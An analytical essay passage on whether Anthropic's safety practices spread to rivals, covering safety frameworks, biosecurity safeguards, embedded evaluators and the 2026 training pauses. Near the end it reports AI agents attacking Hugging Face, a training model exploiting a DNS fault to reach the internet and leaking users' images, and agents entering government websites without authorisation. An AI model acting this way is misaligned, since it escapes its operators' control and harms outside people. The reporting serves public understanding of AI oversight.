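In November Amodei wrote that faster progress now makes the trade-off between influence and speed more acute. That also makes it more important to know how much Anthropic speeds up the field, but neither he nor Zarkesh has given an estimate.

### Would holding back have helped?

One reply from supporters of release is that holding back would have led to larger jumps later. Computer chips keep improving, so if developers stopped building bigger models for several years, the first developer to start again could use a great deal of spare computing power at once. People in the field call this a hardware overhang. Paul Christiano, who helped to invent RLHF and later became an Anthropic trustee, described it as a common argument in OpenAI's early days. In hindsight he thought the effect was real, and he guessed that it mattered more than all the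 extra safety work people would have done if AI had progressed more slowly.

Ellen replies that using more chips also leads companies to make more. Microsoft built more data centres for OpenAI, and the chip maker Nvidia increased production. Altman himself sought investment from the United Arab Emirates in new chip factories. If AI companies create much of the demand for chips, then using up spare capacity now helps increase the supply later. In any case, the overhang argument is a reason to train models steadily, which a company could do without releasing them.

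Another reply is that rivals would have released their own models anyway. Ellen disputes this for the early years. Google invented the Transformer, the design behind modern language models, but its leaders did not make large models a priority until ChatGPT came out. Hao quotes a Chinese researcher who thought nobody in China would have paid for such an expensive project without a clear idea of what it was for. Ellen guesses that OpenAI's existence brought a product like ChatGPT forward by at least a few years, though he says he is arguing one side of the case.

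Anthropic had a working chatbot, Claude, by mid-2022 but withheld it, which is evidence against the view that a similar product would have taken two years to appear without ChatGPT. But Anthropic's founders had come from OpenAI and had helped to build GPT-3, so Claude is not evidence of what would have happened without OpenAI. The argument that someone else would have released a chatbot anyway also proves less than its supporters think, because a two-year delay would have been worth having even if release was inevitable.

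*Anthropic AI made the right call* argues that a second strong company could slow the race by making it less profitable. If OpenAI alone had the best model, it could charge high prices and attract a lot of investment. With several similar models on sale, investors can't tell who will win and should expect lower profits. The theory is reasonable, but Anthropic reached a valuation of about $2 trillion in November 2026 while competing with OpenAI, so competition does not seem to have put investors off.

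The reply most relevant to OpenAI's claim is that without visible products, the public would not press for laws. The history of the EU AI Act supports this, because legislators wrote most of its rules for general-purpose models after ChatGPT's launch. But the launch also brought forward the models those rules have to cover. If ChatGPT made rivals start their largest projects two years early, it would have had to bring the law forward by more than two years to leave Europe better prepared.

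The balance for ChatGPT may not apply to later releases. ChatGPT already showed that millions of people want a chatbot and pushed Google into the race. A new model today therefore probably does less than ChatGPT did to bring in new competitors and money, or to make the public and legislators notice AI. Its main effect on rivals is to take their customers, which gives them a reason to launch sooner and test for less time.

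## Whether safety practices spread to rivals

A company that wants to keep up with Anthropic can launch its models sooner or copy Anthropic's safety practices. The race to the top depends on copying, which is easier to study than launch plans because safety practices usually have a public announcement date.

For each practice, the relevant facts are who adopted it first, who followed and how soon, how much of the original the followers kept, and what else could have prompted them to follow. The table gives the dates for the main cases.

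| Practice | Anthropic | Later adopters | Other possible causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published principles for a model's behaviour | May 2023 | OpenAI, May 2024 | Models doing more complicated work |
| Safety framework | September 2023 | OpenAI, December 2023; Google DeepMind, May 2024; Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI, February 2025 | METR's proposal; requests from governments |
| Strict safeguards against biological misuse | May 2025 | OpenAI, July 2025; Google, August 2025 | Models reaching the same level of biological skill |
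| Long-term access for outside evaluators | Pledge in September 2026, start in October | OpenAI, pledge in September 2026, agreements in November | Attack on Hugging Face; White House Accord |

### Safety frameworks

Anthropic published the RSP on 19 September 2023. OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework three months later, and Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework eight months after the RSP. Anthropic says both followed within "a few months", which understates the gap for Google DeepMind. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a post by Williams and Freund for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), says that 11 companies besides Anthropic had adopted similar frameworks by early 2026, and that many companies modelled their frameworks on the RSP.

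OpenAI may have been moving toward a similar policy anyway. In February 2023, it had called for public standards on when to stop a training run. In late October, five weeks after Anthropic published the RSP, OpenAI announced a new Preparedness team and said it was writing a "risk-informed development policy". It had probably been planning at least some of this before the RSP came out, though a company could decide to do it all in five weeks because a rival had embarrassed it.

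Both companies also knew the people who were promoting the idea. METR, then part of a non-profit called the Alignment Research Center, published its own explanation of the idea a week after Anthropic released its policy. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* includes a dated list of its assessments, and the earliest entry, from March 2023, covers both GPT-4 and Claude. METR was therefore already working with OpenAI and Anthropic six months before either had a framework.

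Before the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, the British government asked the leading developers to publish their safety policies. It also published a list of good practices, the first of which was "responsible capability scaling". Within about six weeks, OpenAI had a public request from a government, a proposal from METR and an example from Anthropic. Without Anthropic's example, OpenAI would probably still have published some kind of framework, perhaps later and in vaguer terms.

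OpenAI and Google DeepMind kept the RSP's basic structure, in which a developer names a dangerous capability, tests for it and says what safeguards it will need. But OpenAI's first version covered persuasion, which the RSP did not, and ruled out releasing any model that OpenAI still rated above "medium" risk after adding safeguards. Google DeepMind called its first version exploratory and published it well before early 2025, when it aimed to have it fully in place.

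The later adopters are easier to explain. On 21 May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised the British and South Korean governments that they would publish safety frameworks by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI all published theirs that month. Anthropic's policy had been public for 17 months, so they could have copied it earlier. If competition for staff or customers had been the main cause, we would expect them to have published at different times, as each felt the pressure. The deadline explains much better why all four published in the same month.

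Anthropic still deserves some of the credit, because the companies in Seoul promised to do roughly what it had already done. But this influence worked through governments, and it required a summit and signed commitments with a deadline. Some signatories had apparently still not produced a comparable framework almost two years later, since more companies signed in Seoul than appear in GovAI's count.

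DeepSeek, a Chinese developer that publishes its models' weights, is a rival that did not follow. Hashim wrote in Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* in December 2025 that the system card for its new model, v3.2, did not mention any safety tests before release. DeepSeek might have run tests without reporting them, and Hashim thought the model was probably not capable enough to be dangerous. He was more worried about DeepSeek's next models, because they would be open too. He also pointed out that a careless rival gives American companies an excuse to cut corners, because a risky release is easier to justify when equally risky models already exist. In this race to the bottom, as in the race to the top, companies adjust to what their competitors do.

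### From voluntary frameworks to law

Three governments have since turned the framework into a legal duty or something close to it. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework, follow it and report serious incidents. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. In July 2025 the EU published a code of practice that developers of the riskiest general-purpose models can follow to show they comply with the AI Act. Meta refused to sign the code, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

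These laws came too late to be the main reason for the frameworks, since most of the companies in GovAI's count had published theirs by February 2025. Some companies may still have acted in anticipation of regulation, because publishing a framework early has little downside for a company that expects to need one eventually. In 2024, California's legislature passed an earlier bill, SB 1047, that would have required developers to write safety protocols, but the governor vetoed it.

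Companies' influence on legislators looks stronger. Williams and Freund say the frameworks served as a foundation for regulation in all three places. This is probably the best evidence for Anthropic's theory, because a law also reaches developers that don't care about their reputation with researchers or customers. However, SB 53 mostly requires companies to be open about their own rules. A developer can comply by publishing a weak framework and following it, so the law has spread the practice to all large developers in California without setting how safe any of them must be.

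Legislators may also have influenced Anthropic. Its Risk Reports were the most original part of the RSP's third version, and Williams and Freund knew of no other frontier developer that explained its release decisions in such a structured way. They also noted that the contents resemble the quarterly reports on catastrophic risk that SB 53 requires and the reports that the EU code calls for. Anthropic may have volunteered to publish reports that it would soon have had to write anyway.

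If companies copy Anthropic when it raises its standards, they may also copy it when it lowers them. Version 3.0 of the RSP dropped Anthropic's commitment to pause if it could not make its models safe enough. Williams and Freund worry that other companies will use this as an excuse to weaken their own promises without adding Anthropic's new reports and safety goals. A rival that wanted to drop a burdensome promise could now point out that the company that invented the policy had found it unrealistic.

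### Safeguards against biological weapons

Anthropic switched on its ASL-3 protections on 22 May 2025, with the release of Claude Opus 4. Eight weeks later OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which can carry out tasks on a computer, and treated it as having "High" biological capability under its own framework. In August Google added safeguards to a new version of Gemini after the model reached an early warning level in Google's tests. Anthropic lists the spread of biological classifiers as one of the RSP's successes, but claims only that "some companies" have built something similar.

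The months before May give a different impression. In the same week of February 2025, Anthropic said there was a substantial chance that its next model would need ASL-3 protections, and OpenAI said its models were on the cusp of being able to help novices create known biological threats. In April, a month before Anthropic acted, OpenAI released its o3 and o4-mini models with a separate monitor that blocked answers to dangerous questions about biology and chemistry.

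Which company acted first depends on what we count. OpenAI was first to put a biological monitor on a new flagship model, while Anthropic was first to announce that it was applying its framework's stricter tier of protection, which also covered the theft of model weights. Rising capability explains the pattern well, because both companies had trained models of similar ability, had frameworks that required them to look for biological dangers, and saw similar results at nearly the same time.

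They also shared testers. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how the company and government institutes in the United States and Britain jointly tested its safeguards against biological misuse. Anthropic was working with the same institutes. If government scientists tell two companies about the same weaknesses, the companies' safeguards will tend to improve together, even if neither is watching the other.

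Copying could still have played a part. Early in 2025 Anthropic published its research on classifiers that are hard to get around, which made it easier for others to build their own. And once Anthropic had released a model with such protections, OpenAI would have looked reckless if it had released a similar one without them.

A better test would be a company whose models were just as strong but which cared less about these dangers. xAI comes close. It released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a published safety report, and safety researchers at both OpenAI and Anthropic criticised it publicly. In August xAI published a model card that described filters for questions about biological and chemical weapons. The timing suggests that criticism from other companies' staff influenced at least what xAI published. But the pressure came from a norm that OpenAI and Anthropic had both helped establish, not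 from Anthropic alone.

### Embedded evaluators

The best-documented case of one company copying another began on 12 September 2026, when Amodei promised in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that Anthropic would give independent evaluators permanent, employee-level access. The same day, Altman called the idea great and wrote "we will do the same", according to LBC's *Tech giants pledge action after AI chief urges slowdown* (2026).

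Rival companies rarely say that they are copying each other, so this is unusually direct evidence, but it doesn't show that Anthropic's pledge was the only cause. Altman added that pacing the frontier had been a main topic of discussion at OpenAI in recent weeks. By then, OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, which gave both companies a reason to act. Amodei's essay seems to have determined what Altman promised and on which day.

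Other rivals did less. Elon Musk agreed with Amodei and suggested that AI companies review one another's models, but he did not commit xAI to outside evaluators. Demis Hassabis, the co-founder of Google DeepMind, thought the direction was right but that "details need working through", according to The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO urges slower AI development as Altman, Musk rally behind call*. One of Anthropic's three main rivals matched the pledge.

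Outside evaluation was already well established by then. OpenAI says it has supported independent evaluations of early versions of its models since GPT-4. In early 2026, several developers gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to the raw reasoning those models wrote as they worked, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. The companies decided which non-public information METR could disclose. When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI gave it a version without the usual safeguards, but OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve what METR wrote about the test (METR, 2026).

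OpenAI had already let outsiders on site before Amodei's pledge. After Hugging Face was attacked, it let two METR employees and a researcher from another non-profit investigate the attack. They had two days at first and six in the end, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI. There was so much material that the three had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment they considered significantly worse than a person's.

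Amodei added a promise of lasting access that would be close to what an employee has and would not depend on a particular incident or model. That promise was new, so we should look for it in rivals' copies.

#### Anthropic's own arrangements

Anthropic began to keep its promise on 15 October. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that METR had started to receive employee-like access and would publish its risk assessments. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, a Reuters story, gives the terms. Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings. It can require narrow redactions, but METR can object to them publicly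 without revealing what they cover.

These publication rights are much better than those METR had when OpenAI's lawyers were approving its June post. But Anthropic did not offer them immediately. Reuters had reported earlier that week that both Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish because they feared losing trade secrets. A person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had recently become more open. The day before the announcement, METR had publicly proposed that developers should allow private interviews with staff and disclose any limits on access. Anthropic was therefore also responding to pressure from an evaluator with a strong reputation.

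Only METR has this level of access. Anthropic has created three tiers of access, and evaluators in the lowest need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit in that tier, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August Risk Report. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and better publication rights after the review.

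#### OpenAI's pilot

On 22 September, ten days after Altman's pledge, OpenAI set out four areas for outside assessors to work on and seven principles for how they should do it. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, noted that OpenAI's requests included time to fix problems before assessors published them. In November OpenAI announced its agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

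The table compares two of these agreements with METR's arrangement at Anthropic.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Permanent, according to Amodei's pledge | Four months | Six weeks |
| Subject | Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices | Whether models could secretly work against OpenAI, and whether OpenAI would notice | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests |
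| Access | Roughly that of Anthropic's risk assessment staff | Selected models, training data and monitoring records | A handful of models, selected tests and records of past runs |
| Limits on publication | Narrow redactions, which METR can question publicly | Redactions of confidential information; limits on using what employees say | Redactions; no results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |

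METR works with both companies, so it offers the cleanest comparison. Its staff can look across Anthropic, while its first assessment at OpenAI covers one training run, the company's largest so far with reinforcement learning. METR can set its own priorities within that run, but OpenAI acknowledged that the scope was narrower than METR's proposal for such assessments. METR's methods are largely the same at both companies, so the difference in scope mostly reflects what each was willing to allow.

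In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. It can ask for more access during the pilot, but OpenAI will decide, and Transluce will report publicly what OpenAI refused. OpenAI also has to approve the staff Transluce sends. Transluce is taking no payment. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive its findings without redactions, so the people who oversee OpenAI should learn more than the public does.

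Mowshowitz's more basic objection is that none of the four assessors will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, which he considers the primary job of an embedded evaluator. He also thinks Goodfire's work looks much like ordinary contract work, since its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers. An outsider who helps a company find bugs is useful but is not in a position to tell the public that the company has broken a promise.

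Critics have also objected that assessors can't see the company's internal messages. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. These restrictions on talking to employees matter because a worried employee is often the best source on a problem that nobody has written down.

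The concern is sharper because OpenAI had recently fired three safety researchers who worked closely on the Hugging Face investigation. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI said they had shared information inappropriately in an outside collaboration. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for the outside investigators. He called Altman's September promise an "awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wanted to walk back. Another, Mikita Balesni, remembered auditors negotiating over small improvements in access and wondering why they had to when Altman had already committed to so much more. All three have a grievance against OpenAI, but Transluce's description supports their main point.

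OpenAI replies that nobody has yet set standards for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It says assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list. Transluce expects to return in early 2027 with broader access. The pilot is also much bigger than what came before it. Apollo's six people will spend four months inside OpenAI, a combined total of about 500 working days, while the three investigators of the Hugging Face attack had a combined total of at most 18.

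The September pledge has therefore changed OpenAI's practices, but less than Altman promised. The adoption rule predicts this, because Altman's reply was easy to make and millions of people could see it, whereas few people will ever read the terms on which Apollo can interview an engineer.

#### How the White House Accord changed the incentives

Six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September, 17 days after Amodei's essay, and promised independent assessment of their safety controls. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as writing that its pilot would "support our commitments" under the accord. OpenAI said only that its efforts also served the accord, though ITPro treats this as an admission that political pressure forced the company to act.

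California sued OpenAI the same week, alleging 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. The lawsuit may have made the announcement more welcome inside OpenAI, but it can't have been the original reason for the pilot, because the company was already negotiating with evaluators in October.

The accord has reached companies that Anthropic's example did not. On 3 December officials met representatives of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX, which owns xAI. The companies agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the year, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They also committed to minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, and will aim to have an independent board committee review their compliance by the same date. If SpaceX and Meta have auditors in January, the accord will be a much better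 explanation than Anthropic's example.

But an external auditor could be an accounting firm that visits for two weeks. The accord requires less than Amodei and Altman promised, so a company can meet it and still fall well short of employee-level access, as Mowshowitz thinks OpenAI's pilot plausibly does. An official standard can spread a practice to every company while giving the more ambitious ones a respectable reason to do less.

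The accord therefore both reinforces Anthropic's example and competes with it. The net effect depends on what the auditors are allowed to see, which should be clearer once the first auditors report.

### When OpenAI went first

If the race to the top works, Anthropic should also copy its rivals, as Amodei says it sometimes does.

Anthropic and OpenAI both publish descriptions of how their models should behave. Anthropic published the list of principles behind Constitutional AI in May 2023, and OpenAI published the first version of its Model Spec a year later. The Model Spec was more practical. It included examples of good and bad answers, and rules for what a model should do when the company, a software developer and a user want different things. In January 2026 Anthropic replaced its list with a much longer constitution that explained its reasoning. Each new document went further than the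 other company's previous one, as we would expect if the companies were competing to be clearer. But their models were also taking on harder work over those years, and would have needed fuller instructions anyway.

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their internal safety tests on the other's public models and published the results, in what OpenAI called a first-of-its-kind exercise. Because they had agreed beforehand, neither had to wait for the other to go first. Each company could also see which problems its rival's tests found that its own missed. For expensive practices, this kind of cooperation may be a more promising way to spread them than competition, since a company that moves at the same time as its rival gives up no advantage.

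The clearest recent example of OpenAI leading is its release, in the second half of November 2026, of data on its models' perplexity over time. Perplexity measures how surprised a language model is by real text. The model reads a passage one token at a time (a token is a word or part of a word) and gives a probability to each token before seeing it. If it gave the tokens that actually appeared the probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on up to *p*ₙ, then

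perplexity = (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*n*)

Suppose a passage has three tokens and the model gave them probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. The product is 1/64, its cube root is 1/4, and the perplexity is the reciprocal, 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. A perfect predictor would score 1, so lower is better. The loss that developers watch during training is the natural logarithm of the perplexity.

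Developers normally keep these figures secret because they show how much a developer is gaining from more computing power and better methods. Outsiders would need them to enforce any limit on pace. Mowshowitz called the release an excellent sign.

Perplexity is only comparable between companies if they test their models on the same text and adjust for differences in how they split it into tokens. A developer could also make its score look better or worse by choosing which passage to test on. And much of recent AI progress has come from reinforcement learning, which can make a model far better at long tasks without improving its ability to predict ordinary text. A model could therefore become much more dangerous while its perplexity hardly changed.

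Anthropic now has to decide whether to follow a competitor's practice, a choice it usually gives to others. Version 3.0 of the RSP includes a promise to make a significant effort to match a competitor's safeguards if there is strong evidence that they work better and Anthropic can adopt them at a comparable cost. Williams and Freund welcomed this as support for a race to the top and urged other companies to copy it. But publishing perplexity is a disclosure and doesn't protect anyone from misuse, so Anthropic could keep its promise without publishing its own figures. It could answer Zarkesh's doubts about its motives by publishing them with any caveats it wanted, or by proposing a better measure and being the first to report it.

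### How good the practices are

Counting frameworks and evaluators shows that a practice exists, but a company can adopt it badly. Several groups have tried to grade the content.

SaferAI rated companies' management of AI risk in 2025, based largely on their safety frameworks. Anthropic scored 35 per cent, OpenAI 33, Meta 22, Google DeepMind 20 and xAI 18. SaferAI classed all of them as weak. OpenAI had nearly caught up with Anthropic, as the race to the top predicts, but both fell far short of what SaferAI considered adequate. The other three companies' frameworks were similar in form but much thinner in content.

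The Future of Life Institute asks a panel of experts to grade companies on a wider range of safety practices. The table shows the overall grades from three editions of its AI Safety Index.

| Company | December 2024 | July 2025 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C | C+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | D+ | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | D+ | C− | C |
| xAI | D− | D | D |
| Meta | F | D | D |
| Zhipu AI | D | F | D |
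| DeepSeek | – | F | D |

Over the year OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's grades rose towards Anthropic's, which barely improved but stayed ahead or level. A supporter of the race to the top could reasonably cite this as evidence, but the institute changed its questions between editions, so some of the change may come from the grading. In the December 2025 edition no company scored above a D for its plans to keep control of AI far more capable than people. Anthropic bases its whole strategy on the danger of losing control of such AI, but on this measure it had no good example for rivals to copy.

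The Foundation Model Transparency Index is less encouraging. Researchers at Stanford and other universities score developers out of 100 on how much they reveal about their training data, computing power, models and users. The average rose from 37 in October 2023 to 58 in May 2024, then fell to about 41 in December 2025. Meta dropped from 60 to 31 and Mistral, a French developer, from 55 to 18. The last edition used a different set of companies and different criteria, so the fall may overstate how much openness declined, but it is still evidence against the idea that companies steadily compete to be more responsible.

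Anthropic was not especially open at the start either. In October 2023, a month after it published the RSP, it scored 36 on this index and OpenAI scored 48. The index gives a lot of weight to training data and labour, areas where Anthropic has never claimed to lead. A company may set an example only in its own specialities, and its rivals have no reason to improve in areas where nobody is ahead of them.

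The longest record of AI companies keeping a shared promise comes from the commitments they made to the White House from July 2023 onwards, which included testing models before release, protecting model weights and sharing information about risks. In 2025, Jennifer Wang and colleagues graded the 16 signatories on what they had publicly disclosed about keeping these commitments. The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI, the company critics most often accuse of recklessness, scored highest, with 83 per cent.

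Companies scored lowest on the security of model weights, averaging 17 per cent, and 11 of the 16 scored zero. Protecting weights is expensive and hard for outsiders to see, so the adoption rule predicts that it will spread slowly. But Wang and colleagues could grade only what companies disclosed, so a zero might mean poor security, or good security that the company preferred not to describe to potential thieves. For practices like this one, an embedded evaluator could find out which, if the company granted access.

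## Whether practices hold when they are costly

Companies have been slow to adopt costly practices such as strong security for model weights. The adoption rule also predicts that when a promise they have already made starts to cost more than it earns, they will weaken it, or leave it in place and ignore it. The record from 2023 to early 2026 mostly fits this prediction. The months since then are harder to explain, because OpenAI and Anthropic both delayed valuable training runs.

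### The promise to pause

Anthropic described its original RSP as a public commitment not to train or deploy a model capable of catastrophic harm until the company had safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. This implied that the company would stop if the safeguards weren't ready, and many people took the promise as binding.

Anthropic's promise always had an escape clause, and Williams and Freund give the wording of two versions. The 2023 version covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless bad actor who was about to cause a global catastrophe that Anthropic's own AI could help to prevent. The October 2024 version allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protection. Anthropic would then make a case to the US government for regulation. An ordinary competitor could meet that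 condition, so the promise already depended on rivals' behaviour 16 months before Anthropic dropped it.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy removed the language that implied a pause. Whatever its rivals do, Anthropic still commits to keep its ASL-3 protections against chemical and biological weapons, and to describe its monitoring once a model could carry out serious sabotage. More expensive measures, such as security strong enough to stop a state from stealing model weights, became recommendations for the whole industry. Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic used to start from strict safeguards, which it could loosen if rivals didn't match them, but now starts from weaker ones, which it will strengthen if rivals strengthen theirs or if it has a clear lead.

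Anthropic also raised a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. Under the old policy, once a model could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company, Anthropic had to make an "affirmative case" that the risks were acceptable. The new threshold is a model that can compress two years of 2018–2024 AI progress into one year, and if a model reaches it, Anthropic is committed only to pursuing the relevant goals in its own plans.

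This threshold may already be close. In the autumn METR reviewed Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff. It estimated that the company was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press story. METR thought much of the extra speed came from AI itself. Anthropic may not have crossed the threshold, because METR compared its pace with a year earlier rather than with 2018–2024 and looked at only one kind of progress. But METR's finding is similar enough to the threshold that Anthropic should explain the difference in its next Risk Report.

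Anthropic no longer implies that it will pause, but it has promised to disclose more about the danger. Its Risk Reports also cover internal models that add significant danger. If the company proceeds partly because a model adds little to existing risk, its board and its independent trust must approve the report. A new Frontier Safety Roadmap lists public goals, such as finding a way to attack Anthropic's own systems that works better than the hundreds of outsiders it pays to find weaknesses. Anthropic grades its own progress on these goals and says they are not "hard commitments". It must bring in an outside reviewer only when a model is extremely capable and the published report has significant redactions.

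### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic judged that the need to comply with its policy had pushed staff to build better classifiers, and that the policy had encouraged rivals to publish similar frameworks. But the policy had produced little agreement about risk, and governments had not stepped in. The company blamed ambiguous evidence, a political climate hostile to regulation, and later safeguards that it could not achieve alone. RAND, the research organisation whose security levels Anthropic uses, calls the highest level "currently not possible". Anthropic considered defining its later safeguards loosely enough to comply easily, but decided that this would undermine the policy's purpose.

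The parts that succeeded were also fairly cheap. Anthropic says it put the ASL-3 safeguards in place at reasonable cost, and a rival could publish a framework for much less. The promise that failed was the one that might have stopped the company from training models.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, gave the competitive reason most plainly when he told TIME in February that it would not help anyone for Anthropic to stop training models, and that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead". This is nearly the opposite of the race to the top, in which a company acts first to change what its competitors do. Each argument can hold for different practices. A company can publish its research alone and hope that others follow, but if it pauses training alone, it falls behind before others have time to follow.

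Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, thinks the old policy was already doing harm. If Anthropic had declared that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, the policy could have required it to pause for years, so there was enormous pressure to find that the model had not crossed it. He doesn't believe staff made unreasonable judgments, but he felt the pressure himself. He also expected a pause by Anthropic alone to fail as a warning. While the evidence was ambiguous, Anthropic would look alarmist, and its rivals would find it easier to raise money and recruit.

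Karnofsky is right that a rule which punishes a company for admitting danger gives it a reason not to look for it. But removing the punishment also removes much of the reason to prepare. He hopes embarrassment will be enough, because outsiders can compare the companies' reports and roadmaps and criticise the weak ones. He also predicted that no frontier developer would slow down significantly on its own because of a policy like the RSP.

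Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but became more positive. They had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause, and they prefer an honest admission to a promise the company wouldn't keep. However, they think a pause would have been a convincing signal of danger, and that people will react much less if Anthropic reports that the risk is too high and releases the model anyway. They also argue that a company that thinks the problem requires collective action should push harder for regulation. Amodei went some way towards this in June when he asked for the government to have the power to block releases.

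They also welcomed Anthropic's promise to try to match a competitor's better safeguards, but the promise applies only if the cost is comparable. A better filter costs two companies roughly the same, but the company with the larger lead loses more by pausing. The promise could therefore help good filters spread, but Anthropic would probably never have to copy a pause.

### Rules that depend on rivals

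Anthropic was not alone in making its safeguards conditional. Google DeepMind and OpenAI both added similar terms in 2025.

| Policy | Date | When the company may apply weaker safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, first RSP | September 2023 | A reckless actor is about to cause a global catastrophe |
| Anthropic, second RSP | October 2024 | Another developer passes a threshold, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards |
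| Google DeepMind, second framework | February 2025 | Other developers don't adopt similar protections |
| OpenAI, second framework | April 2025 | Another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards |
| Anthropic, RSP version 3.0 | February 2026 | By default, for the costliest measures, unless others adopt them or Anthropic has a clear lead |

OpenAI set conditions for adjusting its requirements. It would first confirm that the risk had really changed and publicly acknowledge the adjustment. It would also check that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. Google DeepMind argued that some measures do little good unless everyone adopts them, and presented these as recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic made the same distinction a year later.

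The conditional clauses spread in much the same way as the frameworks had. If the order of events suggests that rivals copied Anthropic's framework, it also suggests that they copied its conditional clauses. The same caution applies to both inferences, since every company faced the same competition and could have thought of such clauses itself.

The reasoning behind these clauses is sound for each company alone but leads to a bad result when all of them follow it. Suppose that one unfiltered model is enough for an attacker, that one is already on sale, and that it creates a 1 per cent chance of a serious attack each year. A second, third or fourth company that removes its filters can truthfully say it adds almost nothing to the risk, because attackers already have what they need. If all four restored their filters together, most of that risk would disappear, but no company can achieve this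 alone.

OpenAI has not openly followed Anthropic in weakening its promises, as Williams and Freund feared rivals might. The main changes it has announced since February have made its rules stricter. In *Path to Astra*, published in September, OpenAI classed a model as Critical for the first time, which meant that the model, GPT-6 Astra, needed stronger safeguards. That month it also called for mandatory safety documentation during training. Loosening is harder to spot, because companies announce new rules but may leave an old one out of the next edition without saying so.

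### Late and missing safety reports

The companies had already fallen short on a promise that was much easier to keep, to publish documentation for their models at release. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 as an experimental model and published its model card about three weeks later. Critics said the card lacked detail, and that summer 60 British legislators accused Google of breaking the commitments it had made in Seoul. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model. xAI published its model card for Grok 4 about six weeks after releasing the model.

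The adoption rule didn't predict this, since a report takes few resources to produce and anyone can see whether it exists. The rule probably failed because of timing. A report due on launch day can delay the launch, which makes it a burden for a few weeks. That burden nearly disappears once the model is on sale, which is when Google and xAI both published their reports. Criticism probably got the companies to publish, but too late for anyone to use the reports in deciding whether to adopt the model.

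GPT-4.1 raises a different problem. A company that promises reports on its frontier models, and also decides which models count as frontier, can skip a report without breaking its promise by deciding that a model isn't frontier. OpenAI may have been right about GPT-4.1, which was less capable than some of its other models, but it could use the same reasoning for a more dangerous model.

### The pauses of 2026

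Within two months, OpenAI twice skipped a report to save a few weeks. A company that does this seems unlikely to stop training its best models.

In August, after its agents had attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI paused frontier training and moved resources to safety, as Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*. OpenAI says it stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on models it was preparing to deploy, and delayed its largest planned run until 28 August.

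OpenAI stopped again after 20 September, halting the training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家. A model in training had exploited a fault in the settings for DNS, the system that translates web addresses into numbers, and gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI also took its frontier training environments off the live internet and built a control room that can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. Webtekno's *OpenAI, "Yapay Zekâyı Yavaşlatma" Çağrısında Anthropic'e Destek Verdi* reports that the agent had reached a public chatbot service, which led to a leak of users' images, and that OpenAI's agents had also gained unauthorised access to government websites.

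At the end of September the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for release in October, because in internal tests the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits. Moveable Feed's *The AI Pause That Should Change the Question* (2026) called this one of the clearest recent examples of a company slowing down because it could not trust a model's behaviour. OpenAI gave up this release but kept developing the series, and by 1 December AISI had published test results for GPT-6.2 Astra.

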